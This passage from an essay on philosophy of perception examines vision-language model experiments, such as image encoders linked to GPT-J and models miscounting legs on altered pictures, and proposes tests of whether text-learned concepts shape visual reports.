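| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% | 31.7% |
| Random parameters | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| None (blind) | – | – | 37.0% |

BEIT's 13 per cent is low, but far above the untrained encoder's 0.4 per cent. An encoder that had never been given any text could therefore pass on information that GPT-J could put into words. When the system with BEIT named the wrong animal, it often still got the general sort of animal right. Its most frequent wrong answer shared 62 per cent of a list of properties, such as having claws or stripes, with the right animal, compared with 59 per cent for CLIP.

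With BEIT as its image encoder, the system answered questions worse than GPT-J did without a picture. An untrained encoder did not have this effect. Perhaps vague or wrong information about the picture is worse than none, because it can lead the model away from the most likely answer.

These failures seem to come mainly from the encoder's response to the image. Merullo and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on each encoder's embeddings and found that BEIT's usually held less fine detail than those of CLIP or NF-ResNet-50, though far more than those of the encoder with random parameters. If an encoder hardly distinguishes a hippo from an elephant, the language model's concepts cannot supply the missing distinction. Training BEIT further on named categories raised its score on one measure of caption quality from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9, with GPT-J unchanged.

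Brandom leaves open how a speaker gets her dispositions, so his account is compatible with BEIT's need for labels. That need is a reason to doubt that a vision model will learn the distinctions that words mark from pictures alone, however many it is given. Children may not learn all these distinctions just by looking either, since adults correct them when they call a donkey a horse.

### Where do pictures turn into words?

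The map might have done all the visual recognition itself, by turning each patch into the embedding of a suitable word. GPT-J would then receive something like "horse, grass, fence" and write a sentence using those words. It would rely on a kind of testimony, as Ruth did when a friend told her the colour of a door.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested whether the map that joins BEIT to GPT-J turns pictures into words. For each embedding the map produced, they found the five nearest tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. On a standard measure of how well words fit a picture, these tokens scored 19.17, about the same as tokens near randomly chosen embeddings (19.22) and well below nouns from people's descriptions of the pictures (27.89). The map therefore doesn't pass GPT-J a list of words.

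The conversion happens inside GPT-J. Schwettmann and colleagues found individual units that become active at patches showing a certain kind of thing and make related words more probable. One unit is active where there is a horse and promotes words such as "horses", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the influential units are in layers 5 to 10 of the model's 28. When the researchers switched off the 6,400 most influential units for a picture, about 1.4 per cent of the units of that type, the probability of the caption's first noun fell by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers made little difference.

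GPT-J was frozen, so text alone had determined how each of these units affects its choice of words. The map allowed pictures to activate them. This is good evidence that the system reports horses with machinery it acquired for writing about them, though only about half of the influential units had a readable effect on words.

Researchers could test more directly whether the system uses one concept or two by switching off the units that matter for reporting horses in images and then asking the model, in text, whether a pony is a horse and whether a horse is a reptile. If its reports and its inferences about horses both got worse, while its answers about boats did not, the two abilities would seem to depend on the same units.

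Schwettmann and colleagues compare their system to the man in Molyneux's question, because the language model had never received a picture and the encoder had never received text. But Molyneux's man had to recognise the cube without practice, and the map was trained on captions, so the system is more like Ruth after some months with her friends.

### What text contributes to seeing

If Brandom is right that observation combines two abilities, better training in reasoning should improve some of a system's abilities with pictures but not others. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. In more than a hundred experiments, they trained language models on different mixtures of text and then added vision to each in the same way. Most of the models had three billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

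The researchers added vision in two stages. They first trained a small network between a frozen encoder and the frozen language model, using a million captioned pictures. They then unfroze the language model and trained it too, on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about two million of which included pictures. Although the second stage changed the language model itself, the pictures and procedure stayed the same when only the text varied, so the text should explain most of the differences.

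Models trained on more computer code, mathematics and science did better on visual tasks that involve reasoning, such as spatial puzzles and scientific diagrams. The benefit grew until such text made up about three-quarters of the training text. A little text about what things look like was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture in one search had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. Average scores across all the visual tests ranged only from 30.7 per cent with the worst mixture to 32.7 per cent with the best.

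The improvement in reasoning appeared with three encoders, two of which had learned from pictures alone, so it doesn't depend on an encoder trained on captions. Simpler perception, such as recognising objects or reading a sign, varied more with the encoder and with the examples in the second stage. When Han and colleagues removed the examples that trained perception, these abilities declined most. General web pages were the best kind of text for perception, especially of small objects, perhaps because they mention many different things.

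This resembles the two-ply account, with text supplying much of the ability to work out what follows and pictures supplying the response. But the resemblance is loose, because scores on the two groups of tests that Han and colleagues associate with reasoning had a correlation of only 0.33, and scores on the two they associate with perception had a correlation of only 0.37. They also admit that the boundary between perception and reasoning is not always clear.

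### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A model's knowledge of the world can also interfere with its vision. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, giving a dog a fifth leg, a chicken a third, and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count features such as these. The models made no mistakes with the unaltered pictures. With the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the usual version instead. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12 per cent.

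Someone who glances at a dog and says that it has four legs has usually seen the dog and inferred the legs. These models also seem to have inferred "four legs" from "dog", though "dog" itself may have been a noninferential report. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't reveal this, because nearly every dog has four legs. Ruth's overall accuracy hid the same problem in the shop with few red scarves.

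The models also showed the reverse of Fodor's favourite example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which knowledge doesn't change how the lines look. Vo and colleagues tested them on this and five other illusions, along with altered versions in which appearances were correct (lines that looked unequal, for example, really were). The models averaged 78.02 per cent on the originals and 23.74 per cent on the altered versions. Four of the five models mostly gave the textbook answer whether or not it fitted the picture, so what they had learned about the illusions overrode what the picture showed.

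With the extra legs, the failure seems to lie in the link between the response and the concept. A simple classifier trained on the vision encoders' embeddings could tell how many legs an animal had with 95.26 per cent accuracy, so the encoders were responding to the extra leg. The models presumably also had the concept of five, since they could use the number in other contexts, but the information about the leg didn't determine what they reported. This diagnosis is only probable, because a classifier built for one purpose may find information that the rest of the model can't easily use. The car logos were often tiny in the picture, and accuracy was 0.44 per cent, so in that case the response itself may have been too weak.

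Newer models still make these mistakes. Vo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered to show an unusual number of ears, wheels or other parts. Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9 to 47.5 per cent, and Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest of the 16, got only 64.6 per cent of the altered pictures right. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures.

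The rise from 17 to 49.5 per cent doesn't measure progress, because the new test used different pictures and offered four answers to choose from. The two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are not their makers' strongest, and the main test allowed no reasoning. The best current systems might do much better when allowed to reason about the picture.

As before, most of the models' wrong answers (77 per cent) were the usual number. The models were especially likely to overlook a missing part. When the researchers removed a part, such as one leg of four, the models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent for added parts.

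Several further tests support the idea that the models were inferring the number from the kind of thing they recognised:

- Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognising the parrot from the picture.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers also raised it by 4.3 points. People hardly needed the warning.
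- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues also looked at attention, which is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. The two models they examined gave more attention to the parts to be counted when they answered correctly. Artificially increasing that attention, without adding any information, raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, though this was with the best of 12 settings for each model. This again suggests that the link is a source of error, but only for a small share of the errors. Some other errors clearly came from a weakness in the response, because these models find it hard to count many small parts even without a misleading expectation. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69 per cent when the correct number was two, but 20 per cent when it was seven or more.

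A failure in the concept would instead show up as contradictory answers about the same picture. Suppose a model reports that a dog in a picture has five legs, then agrees that the dog has exactly four. The first answer shows that the model can respond to the extra leg and connect that response to a number, but the second shows that it hasn't mastered what "five" rules out. To find such failures, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with each other as well as with the picture.

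### Withholding the zebra

None of these experiments isolates what a concept learned from text contributes to a later observation. In the linear-map experiment, the system could have learned about the test animals from captions. Many current models are unsuitable for isolating this contribution because they learn from text and pictures together, so they may never have had a purely theoretical concept of anything visible.

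A cleaner experiment would withhold one concept from all the image training. Suppose the researchers choose "zebra" and remove zebras from the encoder's pictures and from the captions that train the map. The language model's text still describes zebras as striped African relatives of the horse that people have rarely managed to tame. The researchers have to remove the animals as well as the word, since a photograph captioned "wildlife at a waterhole" might show a dozen. If one caption in ten thousand mentions a zebra, three million captions include 300 that do, and a filter that catches 95 per cent of them still leaves 15.

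The researchers would also train a twin of the language model in the same way, but on text that never mentions zebras. This would be expensive but realistic for models of the size that Han and colleagues trained by the dozen. The experiment would then have two stages.

First, they show the original system photographs of zebras without further training. If it labels them "zebra", it has combined what it learned from text with its responses to other things. They also have to count how often it labels horses, tigers and striped shirts "zebra". But Brandom's claim doesn't require success at this stage, because he allows the learner to practise.

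In the second stage, the researchers train the map on photographs labelled only "zebra", and do the same for the twin. Both systems should learn to say "zebra" when shown one. The researchers then show each system a new photograph and ask a question that the picture can't answer, such as whether people commonly ride these animals. The twin has the response without the background, much like Brandom's parrot. If the original system names the animal and answers correctly while the twin only names it, then the role that "zebra" had in text has become connected to the new response. Whether the result is an observation report also depends on whether models make claims at all, which this experiment can't settle.

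The researchers should repeat this with many concepts, because "zebra" is unusually easy to define. A short description that distinguishes a squirrel from other small furry animals is much harder to write.

The closest existing result is Frozen's answer about the Wright brothers, whose names were missing from the captions. But the captions did mention aeroplanes, and the system inferred who the inventors were rather than seeing them.

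### "Striped horse, so zebra"

In the first stage, the system would probably succeed by inference, as Harnad's learner does when she recognises her first zebra. After the second stage, it might still be inferring, or it might have come to report zebras directly, and either way it could be equally accurate. If the model writes out "It looks like a horse with stripes, so it's a zebra", we can read the inference, but it could also go through similar steps internally and produce "zebra" as its first word.

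One test is to remove the premise, as with the rigged cloud chamber. The prompt could say that this park has no zebras and that someone has painted stripes on all its horses. A system that reasons from stripes should stop saying "zebra", but so should a careful system that reports zebras directly, since the prompt implies that its usual response is unreliable here. The difference should appear inside the model. If the response is direct, the picture should still make "zebra" more probable in the earlier layers, and later layers would have to suppress it, just as the physicist has to stop herself from saying "mu meson".

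A more decisive test would use the method of Schwettmann and colleagues to find the units in the language model that promote "stripes" and "horse", then switch them off while leaving the encoder and the map alone. The system would then have to name the animal in a photograph of a zebra and answer a riddle in words: which animal looks like a horse with black and white stripes? The riddle can be solved only from the description, so switching off those units should make the system fail it. If the system also stops naming the zebra in the photograph, its report probably depended on the same description. If it still names the zebra, the report has become independent of the description.

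The encoder would need to detect stripes in either case, but that doesn't make the report inferential, because the physicist's eyes also have to detect the hook in the trail. For Brandom, a report is inferential only if it rests on another claim. But units rarely have only one function, so switching off those for "horse" might damage everything the model produces about animals. The researchers would need to compare the result with that of switching off equally influential units for something else about zebras, such as Africa.

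Researchers could also repeat the test during training, after ten, a hundred and a thousand photographs. A novice learning to sex chicks needs the sheet of rules every time, but may stop thinking of the rules after becoming a professional. If a system changes in the same way, switching off "stripes" and "horse" should prevent it from naming zebras early in training and have less effect as training continues.
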